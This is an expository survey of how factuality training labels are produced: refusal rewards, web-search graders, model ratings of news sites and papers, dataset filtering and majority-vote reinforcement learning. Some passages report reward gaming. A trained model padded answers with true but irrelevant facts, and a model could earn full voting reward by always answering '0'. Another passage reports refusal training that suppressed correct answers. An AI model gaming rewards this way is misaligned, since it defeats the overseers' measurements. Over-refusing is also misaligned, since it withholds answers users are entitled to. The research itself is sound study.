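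Training a model to refuse can also make it withhold answers it knows. Wei and colleagues tested a related method called R-Tuning, which sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target if none matched the answer key. Across four sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 33.5%, but its correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%.

Their own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the student has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

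p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so answering pays only if p is above one half. On the same four sets, wrong answers fell to 20.5% while correct answers stayed almost level at 31.0%.

The balance depends on the value given to a refusal. Wei and colleagues varied it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents included in the prompt:

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
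| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The documents helped the student answer, but the labels came from the benchmark's answer key, and a model only checked whether each answer matched it. If a false answer came up in training, it therefore earned −1 even when the student was confident in it. On new questions without documents, the student still has to rely on its own confidence.

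Commercial models have also moved towards declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini, without web access, answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer model evidently declined about half the questions, and its accuracy hardly changed.

### Web search inside the reward

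Long answers have no answer key, so some developers put a web search inside the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this at Meta with a sped-up version of VeriScore, an existing checking procedure. Llama 3.3 70B split each answer into claims, a program searched Google for evidence on each claim, and Llama decided whether the results supported it. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, received the reward

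R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

where T is the number of claims and F the number with support. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the student's original version, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

| Reward includes | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
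| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The student that gave the most accurate and detailed answers also got the lowest ratings from the judge. It had learned to add true general statements that did not address the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a student in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding relevance to the reward mostly solved this problem, and the main model's reward used only accuracy and relevance.

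These students did not lose detail, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding accuracy alone can produce very short answers. Their accuracy term may have helped prevent this, because it gives an answer with a single supported claim only 1/2 and an answer with 50 supported claims 50/51.

The final test used VeriScore again, but with different models to split the answers into claims and check them. This reduces the risk that the student merely learned what one checker tends to accept, but the two checkers could still make the same mistakes. No people checked the answers, because of the cost.

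*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. A checker, Qwen3 32B, compared the whole answer with passages from the web. The reward was 1 if the checker found no contradictions and 0 if it found any. The model being trained, Qwen3 8B, came from the same model family as the checker.

This training cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, and the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. It reduced errors in short answers by 44.4% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and by 21.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The student's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a student trained on a VeriScore reward.

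Later work has tried to make these rewards easier to compute and harder to exploit. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured about 33 searches for each VeriScore calculation and replaced them with checklists and reward models prepared in advance. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) replaced the general terms for detail and relevance with a list of key points for each question. The list makes it harder to earn reward with true but irrelevant facts, but a person or a model has to choose the points.

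### What a model still decides when documents are the anchor

A document can determine a label independently of the student's beliefs, but a model usually splits the answer into claims, helps choose the passages and decides whether they support each claim. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong label even if the documents are accurate.

How an answer is split into claims matters because the reward depends on the number of claims. If an answer contains ten claims and two are false, its error rate is 20%. Adding ten true but trivial claims halves the rate without correcting anything. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that students can exploit a penalty based on such a rate. Its method weights claims by how much information they carry, so that redundant ones count for less. Any claim that the splitter misses goes unchecked.

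Tian and colleagues largely avoided the problem of choosing passages by using only people and conditions with their own Wikipedia articles. Choosing passages from the open web can reintroduce another model's beliefs. Chen, Asai and colleagues took their training prompts from recorded conversations with OpenAI models. For each prompt, they collected up to ten web pages by searching for what they call the ground-truth response, apparently the chatbot's recorded reply. Pages consistent with that reply may therefore have been easier to find. The researchers also dropped prompts with fewer than three pages, which removed the least documented topics. Even a relevant page may be unreliable, and judging reliability is a separate labeling problem.

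The last step is to decide whether a passage supports a claim. FActScore rated Llama 1's biographies about 8 points more accurate than people did, and its medical answers 3 to 13 points less accurate. This step is difficult partly because the passages may not mention the claim. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported, which discourages models from stating obscure truths. The reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail that no page discusses can pass. Their test was stricter than this reward because it required evidence for each claim.

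### Agreement between factuality graders and people

Few developers have published comparisons between web-connected graders and human fact-checkers. The main figure is still the 75% agreement that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 grader in August 2025. The human checkers assessed only claims that the grader had already extracted, so the figure does not measure how many claims the grader missed. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims the grader and the humans each called false. Two checkers who each labelled a random 90% of claims true would agree on 82% of them.

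OpenAI used its earlier model o3 to grade answers to public question sets. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in an answer, and others searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. Any bias in o3 towards its own answers would have narrowed this gap, but o3 would mark a false claim true for either model if its search failed to correct the misconception.

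The grader's results on ordinary ChatGPT conversations also show a small loss of detail. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking made false claims 4.5% of the time and gave 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with 12.7% and 7.7 for o3. The faster gpt-5-main had an error rate of 9.6% and gave 5.9 correct claims per response, compared with 12.9% and 6.8 for GPT-4o. Some of the missing claims may have been padding, because the count includes correct claims whether or not they are useful.

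The hallucination sections of two later OpenAI reports, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), give no new figure for agreement with people. The alignment section of the GPT-5.6 card does say that the judge for detecting fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of what it flags is not fabricated.

Both cards instead test models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and they measure whether the new model repeats that error. GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to do so than its predecessor. The users' reports give the test some information from outside the models, but users report only the errors they notice. A user who believes that Napoleon was short, for example, would have no reason to report a model for saying so.

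## Language models as raters of source quality

Language models now make many of the decisions about which pages to trust when a grader searches the web and which pages to keep when a developer assembles training text. They rate a source, such as a news site or a research paper, and the rating affects every claim taken from it. A model's information about a source usually comes from what other texts say about it, so the rating may reflect the source's reputation more than its accuracy.

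### Ratings of news sites

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) had nine language models rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1. The paper's current version tests models that OpenAI, Google and Meta released in 2024. Yang and Menczer gave the models only each site's address, such as reuters.com, and told them to answer −1 if they had no information about the site. They compared the answers with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

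On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, where 1 means that they put the sites in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The average correlation between a model and the experts was only 0.50. The models evidently share a good deal that is missing from the expert list, because if they had nothing in common beyond what each shared with the experts, two of them would correlate at about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

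Some of the ratings that language models agree on may be correct. But Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of the rated sites from overlapping training data, in which case they would also repeat the same mistakes. A developer who sees models from three companies agree on a rating therefore has little reason to treat the agreement as confirmation.

Within each company's range, the larger models more often declined to rate sites, mostly obscure ones, while the smaller models made more errors. In a hand-checked sample of 200 sites, five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Developers can use refusals to find the sites that need a label from elsewhere. But refusals don't remove the main disagreement between models and experts, because the models matched the experts about as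 well on the obscure sites they rated as on the popular ones.

To measure political lean, Yang and Menczer took 2,683 sites with a known left- or right-leaning American audience. For each site, they subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating, then compared the two groups. By default, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites, and GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant lean. Eight favoured left-leaning sites when the prompt told them to identify as a Democrat, and all nine favoured right-leaning sites when it told them to identify as a Republican. When told to identify as an "Independent", four still leaned left and five showed no lean. The models' ratings were closest to the experts' under this prompt. Adding one sentence to a prompt can therefore change which outlets a model labels credible.

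A follow-up study, *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026), found much closer agreement with experts. It tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and the older Mixtral 8x7B on 27 American and 20 German outlets. The models' credibility ratings correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones.

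Better models probably do not explain the difference, since Mixtral had the highest correlation on the American outlets. The test was also easier, because it used outlets prominent enough to appear in public opinion surveys. The models may also have remembered the answers. GPT-OSS named one of the study's rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so occasionally. A model that recalls a published rating does pass on outside information, but its recall is not evidence that it could judge an unrated site.

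Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared the ratings with surveys of American voters. The models' ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' trust in the outlets, and at −0.24 to −0.01 with Republicans' trust. The expert ratings were also much closer to Democrats' views. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may appear left-leaning because they follow the experts. This cannot fully explain the lean that Yang and Menczer found, because they measured it relative to expert ratings.

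### How page ratings enter training

FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of web text, is a well-documented example of model ratings deciding what later models read. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built it at the AI company Hugging Face in three steps:

1. Llama 3 70B scored about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. A small classifier learned to predict these scores.
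3. The classifier scored the pages of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the developers kept those that scored at least 3.

This removed about 92% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset built from FineWeb, reports that a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion. The classifier is needed because running a large model on all the text would be too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labeling even the filtered dataset with a large model would cost about $46 million at Google's Gemini Flash prices.

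The scores measure educational value, not truth. A clear, well-organised lesson that repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains could score highly, while a correct but untidy forum post could fail. The classifier cannot correct such mistakes, because it was trained to reproduce Llama's scores.

The filter does carry useful information, since models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on exam-style tests such as MMLU and ARC, whose answer keys did not come from Llama. But Penedo and colleagues compared datasets on eight tests, none of which was designed to detect popular misconceptions, so the improvement does not show whether the filter made the remaining text less likely to contain myths.

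Developers still use both the dataset and the method. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B score 500,000 German pages for coherence, information value and educational quality. *Gaperon* (2025), a project to train English and French models, used a classifier's quality scores to drop pages and to give some of the remaining pages more weight in training.

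The same method could produce a filter for credible sources. Yang and Menczer suggest adding credibility information to training data, and a developer could get that information cheaply from a model. But if the model favoured some outlets for their politics, the filter would apply that preference to the whole corpus, and the next model would learn mostly from the favoured outlets.

### The same text under a different name

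A rater can also judge the same text differently when its stated source changes. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 political, social and health topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions that changed only the stated author, giving 192,000 ratings.

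Average agreement was generally above 90% when no author was named, but it fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2% overall and 24.4% on international politics. It gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, but that expectation has no bearing on whether the statement is right.

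The effect varied by topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author. Many of the statements were opinions, so the ratings measure agreement rather than accuracy. Knowing the source of a factual claim can be a good reason to change its rating, for example when one of two conflicting figures comes from an official register.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models use source names when they have nothing else to go on. They gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, such as two different birth dates for the same person. Both versions were equally plausible. The researchers then added invented sources and measured the change in the probability of choosing version A:

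SP = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives version A 50% without sources and 65% when a government office supports A and a social media user supports B, SP is 0.15.

Across the models, government sources ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. These preferences are a reasonable rough guide, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse them. A grader that collects web pages could similarly favour a rumour because many sites had copied it. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

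The source a model says it trusts does not reliably predict how it will use that source. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source they trusted, in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 38 of them, the stated preference was significantly opposed to the one the model had shown when choosing between facts. A developer who checks a grader's credibility ratings may therefore learn little about how the grader weighs evidence when it labels a claim.

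### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for errors, fraud, plagiarism or ethical violations. A paper can remain famous long after its retraction, so retractions are a way to test whether a model has learned more than a paper's reputation. The test is imperfect, since a paper retracted for plagiarism may still report a true result.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted, corrected or seriously questioned. The model assessed each paper 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On average, 73% of the papers scored between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". Two other papers, accidentally included with a retraction notice in place of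 the abstract, scored close to the minimum. The model could apparently use a retraction notice when given one, but it did not connect the other papers with their retractions.

Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. They asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research. The model endorsed a claim, based on a forged fossil, about the earliest known cheetah species, although the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. It was more cautious about some health claims, particularly on COVID-19.

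A model might not mention a retraction that it could identify if asked, so Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*. The models had no web access and were given the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers retracted before October 2023. GPT-OSS 120B identified 29 of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19. All three missed the same 125 papers, whereas independent errors would have produced about 98 shared misses. A majority vote would have identified 23 retractions, fewer than GPT-OSS identified alone.

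Having the models look for errors in the papers themselves would not have solved the problem, because they report errors in too many papers to separate the reliable ones from the rest. In a separate test on papers from eight journals, the three models reported "clear errors" in most of the papers, and Gemma did so in at least 97% of the papers from each journal.

Searching the web could help, because retraction notices are public, but the available tools used it unevenly. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. They asked five questions about each paper, ranging from an overview of the topic to the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not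 answer all five correctly for any paper. The sample is small and newer tools may do better, but a product designed for scientific searches evidently does not always check whether a paper has been retracted.

A language model can also misjudge sound work because its author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list that included retracted and valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other researchers named Boldt. The chatbots had probably linked his name with retraction without learning which of his papers were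 retracted.

### Reference pages written by a model

Models now rate and cite reference works that other models wrote. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, uses his company's model Grok to write and revise articles. A model that grades a claim by looking it up there is relying on another model's statement. A model trained on the resulting label can then repeat the claim in web text that later models learn from.

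In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that much of Grokipedia's content derives from Wikipedia, so it is not independent of human work. But compared with Wikipedia, it cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Musk created Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, so its supporters might reject the editors' judgement. However, more of its sources are also low quality according to outside researchers' ratings.

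Grokipedia also stopped making corrections for several months. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (Techdirt, 2026) describes a test in which Lawfare suggested adding SpaceX's June stock market listing to the company's page. Other users had already proposed the same well-sourced edit, and some requests had been waiting since the day after the listing. Monakhova reported for the Russian site RB.ru (2026) that Grok later resumed reviewing articles. A grader that used Grokipedia during the pause could have marked a true statement about the listing as unsupported.

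AI systems still cite Grokipedia far less than Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Ahrefs, a marketing software company, counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. These citations appear in answers to users, so they do not show how often graders use either site to label training data. Model-written pages can still be useful. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, says AI is good at finding facts in obscure parts of the internet. Those facts can support a label if the grader follows the citation to the original document and checks it, instead of accepting the encyclopedia's summary.

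### Checking reputation against the record

Reputation is still useful evidence. Nobody can investigate every page on the web, and even the ratings that models gave from a site's address alone correlated moderately with expert opinion. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the experts. The six rating sets behind Yang and Menczer's list agree closely with one another, but raters, like models, can share a political outlook. Wenzel Neves and colleagues warn that Media Bias/Fact Check designed its political scale mainly for the United States, so the scale may misplace German outlets.

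A developer can test a source rating against events that do not depend on anyone's general opinion of the source. For research papers, *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring an AI system's answers by their use of retracted work:

R = 1 − U / max(1, C)

Here C is the number of citations that support a claim, and U is the number of those that point to retracted papers without a warning. An answer scores 0.9 if two of its 20 supporting citations point to retracted papers without a warning. The retractions come from the public records of Retraction Watch and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, so no model has to judge the papers' quality. However, an answer without citations scores 1, and the records miss bad papers that nobody has caught yet.

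News outlets have no comparable central register, but many publish corrections. Researchers could collect reports that later evidence proved false and record whether each outlet that published them issued a correction, and how quickly. This would be better than counting corrections, which would make an outlet that never admits a mistake look perfect. People would have to check the cases, but a few hundred would show whether the outlets a model rates highly correct their errors more often.

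## Majority vote as the training label

A developer without an answer key or reference documents can still derive labels from a model's repeated answers. FactTune scored claims by how consistently a model gave the same answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) goes further by treating the most frequent answer as correct and rewarding the model for agreeing with it, even when that answer is wrong.

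### The method and its gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method, mainly for mathematics. For each question, the model writes N solutions, and a program extracts their final answers, a₁ to a_N. The label y* is the answer with the most votes:

y* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The term 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if solution i gives answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. Each solution then receives the reward

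rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise.

Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model then answers again, and a new vote sets the next label. For each question, Zuo and colleagues counted votes over 64 solutions and trained on 32 of them. They trained on the test questions without the answer key, which is why the method's name includes "test-time".

The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the paper's six main models answered correctly before and after training. The last figure in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

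| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |

The six models gained an average of 15 points on AIME, 20 on AMC and 24 on MATH-500, but only about 2 on GPQA, whose science questions depend more on factual knowledge. The gains in mathematics were genuine, since training did not use the answer keys against which they were measured. A model trained on one test also improved on the others.

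On MATH-500, training on majority votes worked almost as well as training on the true answers. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a similar result when they trained on a separate set of mathematics problems. Their Qwen2.5 7B model's score on MATH-500 rose from 76.4% to 78.2% with either kind of label.

Part of the improvement probably came from shorter answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, so it was failing some easy problems for reasons other than lack of skill. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them, and its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. It may have learned to finish its answers within the limit of 3,072 tokens.

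### How a majority reinforces itself

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and spreads the other 25% over various wrong answers. The leading wrong answer will usually win the vote. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the winner's probability by e, about 2.72, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. (A reward of 1 has exactly this effect in a common form of reinforcement learning, if the penalty for departing from the current model has a weight of 1.) After one round, the wrong answer's probability is

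(0.45 × 2.72) / (0.45 × 2.72 + 0.55) ≈ 0.69

The table follows this question for two rounds, alongside one on which the right answer starts with the 45%.

| | Wrong answer leads: right | Wrong answer leads: wrong | Right answer leads: right | Right answer leads: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| After one round | 17% | 69% | 69% | 17% |
| After two rounds | 8% | 86% | 86% | 8% |

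In the second case, a model can improve without any new information because it already gives the right answer more often than any other answer, and training makes it do so more reliably.

A test usually contains both kinds of question. If the right answer is the model's most common answer on 60 of 100 questions and a wrong answer is more common on the other 40, average accuracy in this example rises from 39% to 55% after two rounds. The developer sees a 16-point improvement, although the model has become worse on those 40 questions.

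Zhang, Yao and colleagues proved that under this reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct. Only that answer earns a reward, so every update makes it more likely, and the updates stop only when the model gives no other answer. They also point out that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, because its answers would always match.

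The proof assumes that the most likely answer wins every vote and that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. In practice, a less likely answer sometimes wins. In the first round of the example, the right answer would win about 7% of votes if each vote were held among 64 solutions. Once the wrong answer had reached 69%, the right one would almost never win.

Real models also use the same parameters for every question, so training on one question can change the answers to others, and can improve them. After training on AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote, which would have been the maximum if training on one question had not affected the others.

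As with FactTune's confidence scores, taking more samples does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that more samples reduce only the risk that a different answer wins by chance. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the majority vote 68% of the time with five solutions and about 95% of the time with 65. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers generally cannot detect such an error without outside information, because a model that is confidently wrong produces the same votes as one that is confidently right.

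### Why scattered mistakes do less harm

Voting can produce useful rewards even when most of the labels are wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on AIME 2024, the vote picked the correct answer to only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched the rewards that the true answers would have given.

The reason is that the model gave many different wrong answers. Its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its answers, so when the label was wrong, most of the wrong answers still differed from it and correctly earned 0. The 92% figure still overstates how well the method works, because whenever the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is wrong too.

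Rewards are much less accurate when many answers share the same mistake. In the example with 30% right answers, the leading wrong answer is rewarded and the right answer is not. Only the scattered wrong answers, which make up 25%, get the correct reward. A popular misconception is probably closer to this case than to a hard AIME problem, because a model tends to repeat it in the same form. These studies did not test misconceptions, however.

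### What happens to individual problems during training

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training instead of looking only at average scores. Across three models and two tests, the models could already reliably solve 44.5% of the problems before training. They newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while 21.6% got worse. The damage varied greatly between models, as the results on MATH-500 show:

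| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

The "extinction window" in the title is the early period in which correct answers still compete with wrong ones. Lin, Kuai and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up getting wrong or answering less accurately. Early in training, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the last third of training, it received almost none, and such problems rarely recovered. This is worse than the simple example predicts, because training not only entrenched existing mistakes but also replaced some correct majorities with wrong ones.

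The figures for Llama may exaggerate the usual damage, since this run was less successful than that of Zuo and colleagues, who trained the same model to 61.6% on MATH-500. The figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. If 53.8% of the problems had ended near zero accuracy, the overall score could not have been much above 46%. Some of these problems may have lost only part of their accuracy, or the score may come from an earlier point in training.

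Wang and colleagues trained five small models and reported each model's accuracy at the end of training rather than its best intermediate result. The table shows their results for plain TTRL on AIME 2025 and on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. "Collapsed" means that training broke down before the end.

| Model | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8% → collapsed | 39.5% → 10.9% |
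| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.4% → 3.3% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.1% → 17.4% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 8.0% → 15.2% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3% → collapsed | 43.5% → collapsed |

Qwen2.5 1.5B collapsed on AIME 2025 when trained on majority-vote labels. The share of its answers that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, but the majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The rising agreement matters more than this small drop in accuracy, because a developer without an answer key would see the model becoming steadily more consistent and could easily mistake this for progress.

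The same model lost much more on MMLU-Pro, where it ended close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. False majorities may not fully explain this loss. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that relies on the model's own answers but makes weaker updates when the vote is close. It raised the model's MMLU-Pro score to 45.3%, so some of the damage from plain TTRL was avoidable. Like plain TTRL, however, this method collapsed on AIME 2025.

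The number of possible answers may help explain why the two larger gains on AIME 2025 came from models that started below 10%. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so mistakes can scatter widely. Multiple-choice questions concentrate mistakes on a few options, and a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer.

Other remedies are also meant to extract more information from the model's own votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) labels an answer correct only when agreement is strong, and also labels some answers wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a simple majority discards useful information about the less common answers.

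Lin, Kuai and colleagues monitored how often the winning answer changed between rounds. Such changes became rare before accuracy fell, which gave an early warning without an answer key. Their method reduces or skips updates on problems that seem at risk and gives a small reward to common minority answers. Qwen2.5 7B scored 24.1% on AIME 2025 with this method, compared with 15.6% with plain TTRL. These methods can protect a correct answer that could still win the vote, but a misconception that the model repeats almost every time would pass even a strict test of agreement.

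### Giving more votes to answers that pass a check

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, added outside information to the vote. A checking model translates each solution's calculations into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's final answer, that answer counts as ω votes instead of one:

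y* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ 1[aᵢ = a], where wᵢ = ω if solution i passes the check and 1 otherwise

The reward is still 1 for agreeing with the winner and 0 for disagreeing. A weight of ω = 5 worked best.

Suppose the model from the earlier example writes 100 solutions, of which 30 give the right answer and 45 give the leading wrong one. Each solution that passes the check gets five votes, and each that fails gets one. If the check passes 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the right answer receives 18 × 5 + 12 = 102 votes and the leading wrong one 9 × 5 + 36 = 81. The right answer now wins, even though the check judges only 74% of the solutions correctly, close to the 73–75% that Liao and colleagues measured for their checker. Because of these errors, discarding every solution that failed the check worked less well than giving it a single vote.

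The benefit depended on difficulty. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on the five levels of MATH-500. Plain voting did better here than in the original study.

| Difficulty | Before training | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

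Checking added almost nothing on easy problems, where the majority was usually right already, and about 2 points on harder ones. On AIME 2024, it raised the same model's score from 15.8% to 20.8%. This is a relative gain of 31.6%, but only 1.5 more correct answers, because the test has 30 problems. Still, weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

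The checker was a small programming model that solved only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers. Running the code also contributed to the gain, since the AIME score rose only to 18.3% when the checker judged the solutions without running any code.

The largest gain came on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The checker translated each solution into logical statements, and a solver program tested those statements for consistency. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of the puzzles before training, 48.6% after plain voting and 78.5% after weighted voting.

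Weighted voting works only if wrong answers fail the check more often than right ones do. If the check in the earlier example passed each answer 60% of the time, the wrong one would win by 153 votes to 102. Liao and colleagues found that a very weak checker can make the labels less stable than plain voting does.

Many factual claims cannot be checked by calculation. A solution might say that Napoleon stood 5 feet 2 inches tall and was therefore unusually short. A Python program would correctly convert this to 157 cm, and the answer would pass. But the measurement was in old French units, which make it about 168 cm, and the arithmetic would not reveal this. Liao and colleagues suggest extending the method to systems that retrieve documents. A retrieved page could correct the units, but if it repeated the myth, every answer that agreed with it would count five times in the vote.

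## Panels of different models that make the same mistakes

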